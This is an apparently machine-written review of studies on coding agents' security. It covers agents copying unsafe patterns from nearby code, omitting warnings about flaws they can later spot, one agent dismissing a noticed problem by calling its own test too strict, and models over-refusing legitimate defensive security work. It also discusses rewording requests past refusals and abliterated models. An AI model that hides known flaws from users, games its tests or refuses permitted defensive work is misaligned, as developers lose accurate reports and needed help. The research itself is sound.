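Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) looked for a cause in the code around the task. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, they gave agents the same task several times and changed only how safe similar code elsewhere in the project was.

Their more controlled experiment used 96 backend tasks, covering 24 small services in each of four programming frameworks. A backend is the part of a web application that runs on the server. In each task, the agent had to write one service in a project that could already contain up to five finished ones. The new service did not depend on the existing services, so the agent had no need to read them. In one condition the existing services were secure, in another they had weaknesses that the new service could also have, and in a third there were no existing services. The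 researchers then tested the new service's features and ran exploits against it for seven CWEs, including SQL injection and path traversal.

The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. For each task, the researchers removed the code around a known memory flaw and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the flaw. Each project also contained similar code elsewhere. In one task of each pair, most of that similar code followed a safe pattern, such as checking a length before writing, and in the other it did not. An agent succeeded if the project built and the proof of concept no longer triggered the flaw. This is a weak test of whether the new code did what the description specified, since apart from avoiding the flaw it only had to compile.

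Both experiments use a measure that gives no credit for security without function:

$$
\text{score}(y) = \text{works}(y) \times \prod_{v \in V} \text{safe}_v(y)
$$

Here $y$ is a program that an agent wrote for a task, and $V$ contains the types of vulnerability that the task could involve. The function $\text{works}(y)$ is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't, and $\text{safe}_v(y)$ is 1 if the test for vulnerability $v$ finds nothing and 0 if it finds a flaw. The formula multiplies these values, so a single failure gives the program a zero. A login service that parameterised its query but stored passwords with MD5 would score zero if the tests covered both SQL injection and weak password hashing. The secure-pass rate is the average score over all tasks and programs, and the researchers calculated it separately for each kind of surrounding code.

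Without extra instructions, unsafe neighbours lowered the secure-pass rate for backend services by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Each agent wrote 288 programs per condition, so a 2.1-point drop is about six programs and could easily be chance. Still, all three agents did worse with unsafe neighbours and better with safe ones, which raised the average by 4.4 points. Seeing a nearby file without a parameterised query doesn't remove an agent's ability to write one, so lack of knowledge can't explain a drop below the rate without neighbours.

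In the C and C++ projects, the secure-pass rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was unsafe than when it was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%, and the smallest drop among five agents was 25 points. The backend figure for the same comparison is 7.8 points. The 3.4-point figure isn't comparable with either, because it compares unsafe surrounding code with none.

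The rest of the difference has several likely causes. The C and C++ tasks required agents to read the surrounding code, and the researchers chose flaws that had similar code elsewhere in the project. Only 253 of 804 candidates met that condition in an automatic search, so the effect on a typical task is probably smaller. The safe version also contained a working example of the missing check, which an agent could copy without knowing about the danger. The 35.4 points therefore include cases where agents learned what to do from the safe code as well as cases where they failed to use what they already knew.

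Memory is a less likely cause. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its runs, though it had no network access, and GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering that code in 64% of its runs. But an agent has the same memories in both versions of a pair, so memory alone can't explain the gap between the versions.

### Prompts about style and caution

Developers often tell an agent to match a project's existing style. Sun and colleagues tested that instruction, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, and a general reminder to follow good security practice. In the C and C++ projects, the gaps between safe and unsafe surroundings changed as follows:

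| Added instruction | Range of gaps across five agents |
|---|---:|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

The general reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 42% to 68% with unsafe surroundings, and from 91% to 100% with safe ones. Because the reminder contained no information about the flaw, most of the rise probably reflects knowledge that the agent already had but did not use, though the reminder may also have made it work longer. The remaining failures could be due to either missing knowledge or knowledge that the agent still did not use.

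The warning about existing code seems to have made the agents rely less on all of it, rather than reject only the unsafe parts as its wording suggests they should. In the backend tasks, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to its rate without neighbours, partly helped GLM 5.3 and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Safe neighbours also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to follow their style.

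### An experiment that found no copying

Wu, Li and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (December 2025). They showed six models 200 flawed C and C++ functions, one at a time, and asked for a new function in the same style. For comparison, they also showed the models the repaired versions. A language model then checked each new function for the weakness found in the original.

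The checker reported the weakness in 48.7% of the functions written after a flawed example and 45.4% of those written after a repaired one. The difference was not statistically significant for any model, and the researchers conclude that models don't pick up vulnerabilities from examples in their context.

The two studies used different tasks. The main prompt in the 2025 experiment required a function that solved a different problem in a different domain. If the flawed example is an image decoder that fails to check a length, and the new function only compares two dates, the same mistake may not be possible. Sun and colleagues also found little effect when the neighbours' weaknesses could not occur in the new service. In their C and C++ tasks, by contrast, the project contained code that did nearly the same job as the missing part.

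The difference in task may not explain everything. Wu, Li and colleagues tried three other prompts, including one that asked for exactly the same coding techniques, and report consistent results. But with 200 functions in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the 7.8-point backend gap. In all six comparisons, flaws were more common after a flawed example, by 1.0 to 5.5 points.

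The checker also knew which weakness to look for and had to answer yes or no. AWS found that models often flag safe code under such conditions. Random errors in both groups would make a real difference between them look smaller. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by running exploits.

### Recognising a flaw after writing it

The ETH Zurich team also checked whether agents could see the flaws they had just written. They showed three agents the unsafe C and C++ programs each had written in unsafe surroundings and asked whether the code contained any bugs. In a separate copy of the same conversation, they asked the agent why it had written the code that way. They also checked whether the agent's original closing message had warned the user about the flaw.

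| Agent | Warned the user unasked | Identified the flaw in a review | Credited similar unsafe code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 75.8% | 78.8% |

On average, agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of reviews. Vague warnings and unrelated bugs didn't count, so the agents can't have reached this figure by calling everything unsafe. A complete lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain these flaws, at least. The models in *Broken by Default* also recognised most of the flaws in their own code.

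However, the researchers asked the question only of agents that had written vulnerable code, so the results don't show how many nonexistent bugs the same agents would have reported in safe programs. A developer who added a review step would have to deal with those false reports too. Each agent wrote at most 60 programs in this part of the study, so the percentages are based on a few dozen vulnerable ones.

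Identifying a flaw in a review also doesn't show that the agent was aware of it while writing the code. It may have noticed that a check was missing and left it out for consistency, or it may never have considered the question until someone asked. Both count as unused knowledge, but they are different failures. Kimi-K3 dismissed a problem it had noticed when it argued that its own test was too strict. The reviews in the ETH Zurich study can't show how often that happened.

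### How far to trust an agent's explanation

In 76.5% of explanations, the agents attributed the unsafe code to another part of the project with a similar flaw. An explanation given afterwards may not reflect what caused the decision. The agents could still see the whole conversation, including the files they had opened, and could have worked out a plausible reason by rereading it.

One agent's behavior during the task provides better evidence. Sun and colleagues published two of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to build the path for a new file on a card, and the project contained similar code for another type of card. In both runs, the agent wrote before making the edit that it would reuse that code. In the run where the surrounding code was safe, it also copied the length check, and its program resisted the PoC. In the run where the surrounding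 code was unsafe, there was no check to copy, and the program crashed.

The agent's statement about copying therefore accurately described where the code came from in both runs, but it doesn't explain why the agent failed to notice that a check was missing. The agent gave essentially the same reason for a safe program and an unsafe one, so the reason doesn't account for the difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents can put consistency with a project ahead of security. That implies a choice between the two, but an agent that never thought about security would have given the same explanation.

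The controlled comparison provides a check on the 76.5% that doesn't rely on the agents' own explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58% of the time when the surrounding code was unsafe and 9% when it was safe. If that 9% would have failed anyway, the unsafe code accounts for 49 of every 58 failures, or about 84%. This isn't a direct test of the explanations, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the three agents that had to give them. But it suggests that agents do not greatly exaggerate the influence of existing code when they blame it about three-quarters of the time.

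### Warnings that nobody requested

Security vigilance includes telling people about flaws in code they already have. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Consider Security?* with 300 Stack Overflow questions that included insecure code but asked about something else. In one, a programmer asked why a script that downloaded web pages was adding stray characters to its output. The script also turned off the check that confirms a website's identity. All three models tested explained the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

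The researchers divided the questions into two sets of 150. In the first set, somebody on Stack Overflow had already pointed out the security problem. In the second, nobody had, and the researchers also renamed variables and rearranged the code to make it harder for a model to recognise.

| Model | Warned when a person had too | Warned when nobody had, with altered code |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
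| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

Sajadi and colleagues think the models did better on the first set partly because the discussions were in their training data. That is plausible, but the flaws people commented on may also have been the most obvious ones. The second set also contained a wider variety of weaknesses, and the changes to the code may have hidden some of them. Altering only half of each set would have helped to separate these causes.

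The models warned most often about passwords and keys written into the code or saved in log files, doing so in about 30% of the relevant answers. They rarely mentioned path traversal. Their warnings usually explained the cause, the danger and the fix more fully than Stack Overflow users' comments did.

All three models are now old, and the researchers did not separately test whether they could find the flaws when asked, so the low rates could reflect either ignorance or inattention. The ETH Zurich results better distinguish the two. Claude Opus 5.5 identified its own flaw in 64.2% of reviews but had warned about it in only 11.8% of its closing messages. The two figures come from overlapping rather than identical sets of programs, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that current agents often fail to report flaws they can find when asked.

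### Four ways that principle and result can differ

Patir and colleagues looked for unused knowledge by taking each model's score on questions about secure coding and subtracting the share of its programs that both worked and were secure. They call the difference the knowledge–actuation gap, where "actuation" means turning a principle into code. The gap averaged 47.9 points on small programming tasks and 72.9 points on complete web applications.

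These numbers overstate how much security knowledge goes unused. A quiz with fixed answers gives credit for lucky guesses, and a web application has to run before it can count as secure. Qwen2.5-14B produced a working application only 12.8% of the time. Its other attempts count towards the gap, even though many probably failed for reasons unrelated to security.

Their analysis of working programs is more useful. For each attack, they listed the secure-coding principles that should prevent it, had language models judge whether the program followed them, and compared those judgments with whether the attack succeeded.

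| Outcome | Follows the expected principles? | Attack fails? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled success | Yes | Yes | A query passes the username and password separately from the command |
| Secure by other means | No | Yes | A program confirms that a file is inside the permitted folder, where the judge expected a list of allowed names |
| Compliant but vulnerable | Yes | No | A program checks that a value is valid text but not that it lacks the characters that cause the harm |
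| Actuation failure | No | No | A web page displays a visitor's text without making it harmless |

"Principled success" was the most common outcome. The judge also recorded two mixed outcomes: 1,100 cases where the code was secure by other means, and 287 where it was compliant but vulnerable. Most disagreements between principle and result therefore arose because the expected defence was narrow, not because the code failed.

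The compliant but vulnerable programs are not clearly cases of either ignorance or unused knowledge. The model checked the input but tested the wrong property, so a reminder to validate input would not have helped. The web page that displayed a visitor's text unchanged is closer to unused knowledge, since the same model could explain the standard defence in the quiz. That model had also received extra training in secure coding.

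### Does caution cost working features?

A defence can damage the feature it protects, as a login page that strips apostrophes locks out O'Reilly. If extra caution regularly broke features, a model that concentrated on the requested task would be making a defensible trade. Three of these studies measured function and security before and after making a model more cautious:

| Change | Model | Working | Working and secure |
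|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark*: one-sentence reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% to 87.6% | 24.7% to 46.2% |
| Same reminder | GLM 5.3 | 87.1% to 87.6% | 21.3% to 38.2% |
| Same reminder | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% to 91.8% | 22.0% to 37.6% |
| Same reminder | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% to 70.4% | 18.0% to 19.1% |
| SusVibes: agent lists likely risks first | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% to 50.0% | 11.8% to 14.5% |
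| SusVibes: prompt names the real risk | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% to 55.4% | 11.8% to 15.1% |
| Patir and colleagues: security reminder, small tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% to 82.4% | 60.5% to 72.3% |
| Patir and colleagues: model criticises and revises its code, small tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% to 59.7% | 60.5% to 57.1% |

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* added a sentence to the prompt asking for code that met the functional requirements and was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". For three of the four models, this raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points and changed the share of working programs by no more than 2.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, which fits the experts' impression that it lacked basic defensive skills.

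Wu, Ge and colleagues conclude from the remaining failures that models still lack secure-coding knowledge. That probably explains some of the failures, but the reminder was very general, and the models still did badly on withheld data and forbidden addresses, where they might have needed to know the policy. The improvement is also evidence against the conclusion, because one sentence with no technical content nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

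In SusVibes, one of two strategies for making an agent consider security appears to have reduced the number of working programs. When the agent first chose likely weaknesses from a list and then wrote the feature with those in mind, 13 fewer of its 186 programs worked, and only five more were both working and secure. Zhao and colleagues found that this extra step made some insecure programs secure but broke some that had already been secure. They report a seven-point drop in working programs for both strategies, but the second, naming the real risk, led to only three fewer working programs and six more secure ones, a difference small enough to be noise.

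The agent's choice of weaknesses may explain why listing risks did more harm. It selected an average of 7.2 types per task, when the true number was about 1.1, and it often missed the right one. Defending against about six irrelevant weaknesses gives the agent more chances to break something. A vague instruction to think about every risk may therefore do more harm than a precise warning.

The two benchmarks also had different baselines. The SusVibes agents' original prompt already included a general security reminder, so the experiment measured the effect of adding further caution, while the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* compared a reminder with none. SusVibes used a single model from 2025, and newer models may be better at writing code that is both secure and functional. But SusVibes is more likely to detect a broken feature, because it averages 67 functional tests per task against 11 in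 the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Some of the newer models' cautious programs may have had faults that the 11 tests missed.

Patir and colleagues found the clearest case of security revisions breaking working code. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had to criticise its own code for security problems and revise it, the share of working programs on small tasks fell by 25 percentage points. Nearly all the programs that still worked were secure, but slightly fewer programs were both secure and working than before. In one task the model switched to a stronger form of encryption, which would count as an improvement if only security were scored, but the program that had to read the result could no longer decrypt it.

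Function and security can also improve together. The same model did best on the small tasks when it worked as an agent with access to files and a command line. It produced working programs 96.6% of the time and working, secure ones 91.6% of the time, without being taught anything new about security. The agent could run its code and see whether a defence had broken something, which a model that only rereads its own answer can't do.

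## When refusals get in the way of repair

A model can miss a flaw during ordinary coding, but it can also fail by refusing to help because a request concerns security. AI companies train models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and some also run classifiers, programs that screen requests and can block them. Someone repairing the login lookup may need to ask how an intruder would get past it, and an intruder would ask the same question. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

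### Refusals in a defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professionals who have permission to attack them. The researchers searched the models' answers for phrases typical of refusals and found them in 291, or 12.2%.

| Type of prompt | Refusal rate |
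|---|---:|
| System hardening (making settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Contains a security-sensitive word | 30.5% |
| Contains no such word | 11.2% |
| States the user's authorisation | 21.8% |
| Does not state it | 11.6% |

Models refused prompts containing any of 11 sensitive words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", 2.72 times as often as other prompts. They also refused more often when the prompt said that the work was authorised or that the user was on the "blue team" (the defenders). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat such statements as a sign that the request is sensitive, or may have learned that attackers often make these claims falsely.

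None of the categories covers repairing a known flaw in source code, so the refusal rates can't be applied to repair benchmarks. The models are also old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The total of 2,390 counts one answer per prompt and does not divide evenly by three, so the three models can't all have received the same prompts. Some of the difference in their refusal rates may come from what the students asked.

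### Wording or riskier requests

The abstract describes the prompts without sensitive words as "semantically equivalent" to the others, but the 2.72 figure compares different requests that students wrote. A student who writes "payload" is probably more likely to be asking for something an attacker could use.

Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt ranked a refused prompt above an accepted one about 83% of the time. One that used only the sensitive words and statements of authorisation did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that models react to a request's resemblance to harmful ones. But the refused requests may also have been riskier, and the analysis can't separate these two explanations.

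The groups are also small. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained a sensitive word, and that these account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Prompts with both a sensitive word and a statement of authorisation were refused 50% of the time, but there must have been only about ten of them.

A rewording experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of authorisation. When the researchers removed the authorisation statements and kept the technical request, the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they appear to have reworded only the prompts that a model had refused. If so, the rate could not have risen, and any random variation in a model's answers would account for some of the drop.

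The method of counting refusals may also have affected the comparisons. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", and a helpful explanation of a malware sample might contain either. This would inflate the refusal rate for malware analysis more than for log analysis.

In a check of 200 answers, the phrase search flagged 50% as refusals and human readers 35%, with agreement on 80%, which implies 35 false alarms and five missed refusals. Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits, but most answers in the full set were unflagged, so even a low rate of missed refusals would matter. At the same error rates, the full set would contain about 100 false alarms and 100 missed refusals. These would cancel out, so the overall refusal rate of 12.2% could be about right even if many individual labels were wrong.

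The study provides good evidence that these models sometimes refused legitimate defenders, but much weaker evidence that particular words or a statement of authorisation caused the refusals.

### The same model with fewer refusals

Comparing two versions of one model removes many of these differences. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 each with a publicly released version altered to refuse less. They gave both versions the same code and prompts, in three wordings: a neutral code review, a review that the user says is authorised, and a review phrased in security terms.

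They divide a model's usefulness into two parts:

$$U = C \times Q$$

Coverage, $C$, is whether the model gives a usable answer. Answer quality, $Q$, is how good the usable answers are. End-to-end usefulness, $U$, combines them, so an unusable answer scores zero. If a model returns a usable patch for 80% of flaws and 75% of those patches work, its end-to-end score is 60%.

Refusals made little difference on tasks that only asked for a diagnosis. Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time. Accuracy did vary with the prompt's wording, even with the code held constant. The original Gemma named the correct CWE for 23% of samples under neutral wording, but only 17.25% when the prompt stated the user's authorisation. The altered version barely changed, and the original Qwen improved from 12% to 14.5%.

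For patching, Li and colleagues used only Gemma, with 59 Java vulnerabilities from Vul4J in each of the three wordings:

| Wording and version | Attempts | Usable patch | Compiled | Stopped the PoC | Passed all tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral, original | 59 | 32 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Neutral, altered | 59 | 40 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Authorised or security terms, original | 118 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
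| Authorised or security terms, altered | 118 | 80 | 39 | 10 | 5 |

In the pooled results reported in the abstract, 32.8% of the altered version's patches compiled, compared with 9.0% of the original's. Most of that gap comes from the prompts that mentioned authorisation or security. On neutral prompts, the original fully repaired one more flaw than the altered version. It also did slightly better in Python (6 repairs out of 71, compared with 5) and in C and C++ (7 out of 65, compared with 4).

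Wording therefore seems to have determined whether the original Gemma produced a patch. Its unusable answers were not necessarily refusals, because an answer also counted as unusable if the software could not read a patch in it. Even under neutral wording, 27 of the original's 59 answers were unusable. Only eight of the 354 Java attempts passed every test, which is too few to tell which version repairs better.

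The altered versions may also differ from the originals in ways other than refusing less. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) reports a similar comparison on tasks that involve triggering or exploiting flaws in test environments ("abliterated" means altered to refuse less). An altered GLM model succeeded on 36 of 120 tasks, against 22 for the original. The three other main comparisons showed no clear difference, and a separate set of runs by an outside provider reversed the GLM result. Another language model reviewed excerpts from 650 runs of the original models and labelled none of them a refusal. The excerpts were incomplete, but they provide no evidence that the altered model's extra successes came from fewer refusals.

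### The case for refusing

A model usually can't check who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer about to patch them or from someone who wants to exploit them.

Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that stated purpose is unreliable because attackers can lie about it. In one of their tests, three leading models refused a request with one introduction but complied with the same request under another, and a model that can be persuaded this way gives little protection.

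One of Campbell and colleagues' examples supports this view better than it supports theirs. Llama refused to write a tool that would try default passwords across a network, then outlined one after the researchers reworded the request. An attacker could have used that outline as easily as a student, though the researchers present the initial refusal as needless.

Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content instead. They ask how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. They also note that a small share of attacks causes much of the damage, so wrongly accepting one request could do more harm than wrongly refusing many.

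On these criteria, refusing to parameterise the query in the login lookup would be very hard to defend, because the patch carries out no part of an attack and plainly helps the defender. The harder cases are the steps around a repair, such as writing a PoC to confirm the flaw or attacking the patched program to test the fix. Those steps produce the feedback that helped agents so much in PATCHEVAL, but they also look the most like an attack.

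Refusals can hinder repair even when the reasoning behind them is sound. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose models without safeguards, while defenders inside organisations often can't. How much this matters depends on how capable the unrestricted models are. Refusals are also harder to get around for an agent working alone than for a person, who can reword the request or do the work by hand.

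### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic now try to verify users outside the conversation, through OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The companies check who applicants are and what they do, then relax some safeguards for those they approve.

| Access | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | Secure code review and patching | Code review, patching known issues, sorting security alerts |
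| Individuals and organisations | Blue: malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Defense: malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Organisations only | Red: penetration testing and exploit development | Red Team: the same; Specialized: testing critical infrastructure |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also requires individuals to use a physical security key. Anthropic keeps participants' data by default to look for misuse, and reviews Specialized applications with the US government. An earlier version of Anthropic's page lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including the legal environment it operates in and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies. OpenAI's application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, acknowledges that vetting will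 not prevent all misuse.

Approved users may still encounter refusals. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block permitted work. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and the Blue tier does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A defender with Blue access therefore has to choose between the newest models and one that refuses less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often its models complete advanced requests, such as requests for exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. These requests resemble attacks, so the figures provide almost no evidence about repair. Neither company's programme pages give a refusal rate for repair requests.

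*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) includes a small comparison on private repair tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 0.233 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.200 through Daybreak Blue. Each average covers ten combinations of environment and instructions, and the underlying models may differ. If the companies already let everyone patch known flaws, verified access might not raise such scores much.

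### Counting a refusal

Suppose model A refuses 20 of 100 repair tasks and repairs 60 of the other 80, while model B refuses none and repairs 65. If the benchmark counts refusals as wrong fixes, B scores higher, 65% to 60%. If it drops them, A scores higher, 75% to 65%. If A had attempted every task, it would have repaired between 60 and 80.

The 60% figure, which counts refusals as failures, is the right one for a developer who wants to know how often model A will deliver a repair. It understates A's ability if A could have repaired some of the tasks it refused. The 75% figure leaves out the refused tasks, so it may overstate A's ability, because those tasks could be the hardest. If a benchmark publishes only one of these figures, readers can't tell how often a model tried to repair a flaw and failed, and how often it refused.

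In the Java results from Li and colleagues, the altered Gemma produced six full repairs and the original produced two. Full repairs made up 5.0% of the altered model's usable patches and 3.8% of the original's, a much smaller relative difference.

Benchmarks differ in how they score refusals. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, records provider refusals separately but counts them as failures in the headline score. Refusals occurred in 24 of 96 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with Claude Opus 5, but in no run of the three other agents. Repair tasks would probably trigger fewer refusals, since these agents had to write exploits. Heldt and colleagues exclude blocked runs from their cryptography comparisons and never score a missing result as zero. This avoids mistaking refusals for inability, but the results then cover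 only the tasks that providers allowed.

A refusal can also distort more than one model's score. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, record 1 for a successful repair and 0 for anything else, then estimate ability and difficulty together:

$$\Pr(y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is agent $j$'s result on task $i$, $\theta_j$ is the agent's ability, $\beta_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ converts its input to a probability. Scoring a refusal as 0 tends to make the agent look weaker and the task look harder. *SecProbe* uses those estimates to choose or create the next tasks, so the error could affect those too.

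Some safeguards send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it, so there is no refusal to count. When Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on general tasks in *Permission Denied*, they kept Anthropic's default setting for Claude Fable 5, which passes flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A score reported for Fable 5 can therefore include work by a weaker model.

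Testers also need a stricter definition of refusal than a list of phrases. Zabihi and Pelaseyed count a refusal only when the model declines, in visible text, all or a necessary part of the task for safety or policy reasons. A warning followed by the requested work doesn't count, and neither does a missing file or an agent that stops early. A repair benchmark that used this definition could publish the number of refusals beside both success rates. It could also state whether the model or a provider's classifier declined, what the prompt said, and what level of access the testers had.

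An evaluation could also repeat the refused tasks in neutral wording. If the model then repairs the flaw, it already knew how. The original Gemma fully repaired two of the 59 Java flaws when the prompt asked for an ordinary code review, and none of them when the prompt mentioned authorisation or used security terms.
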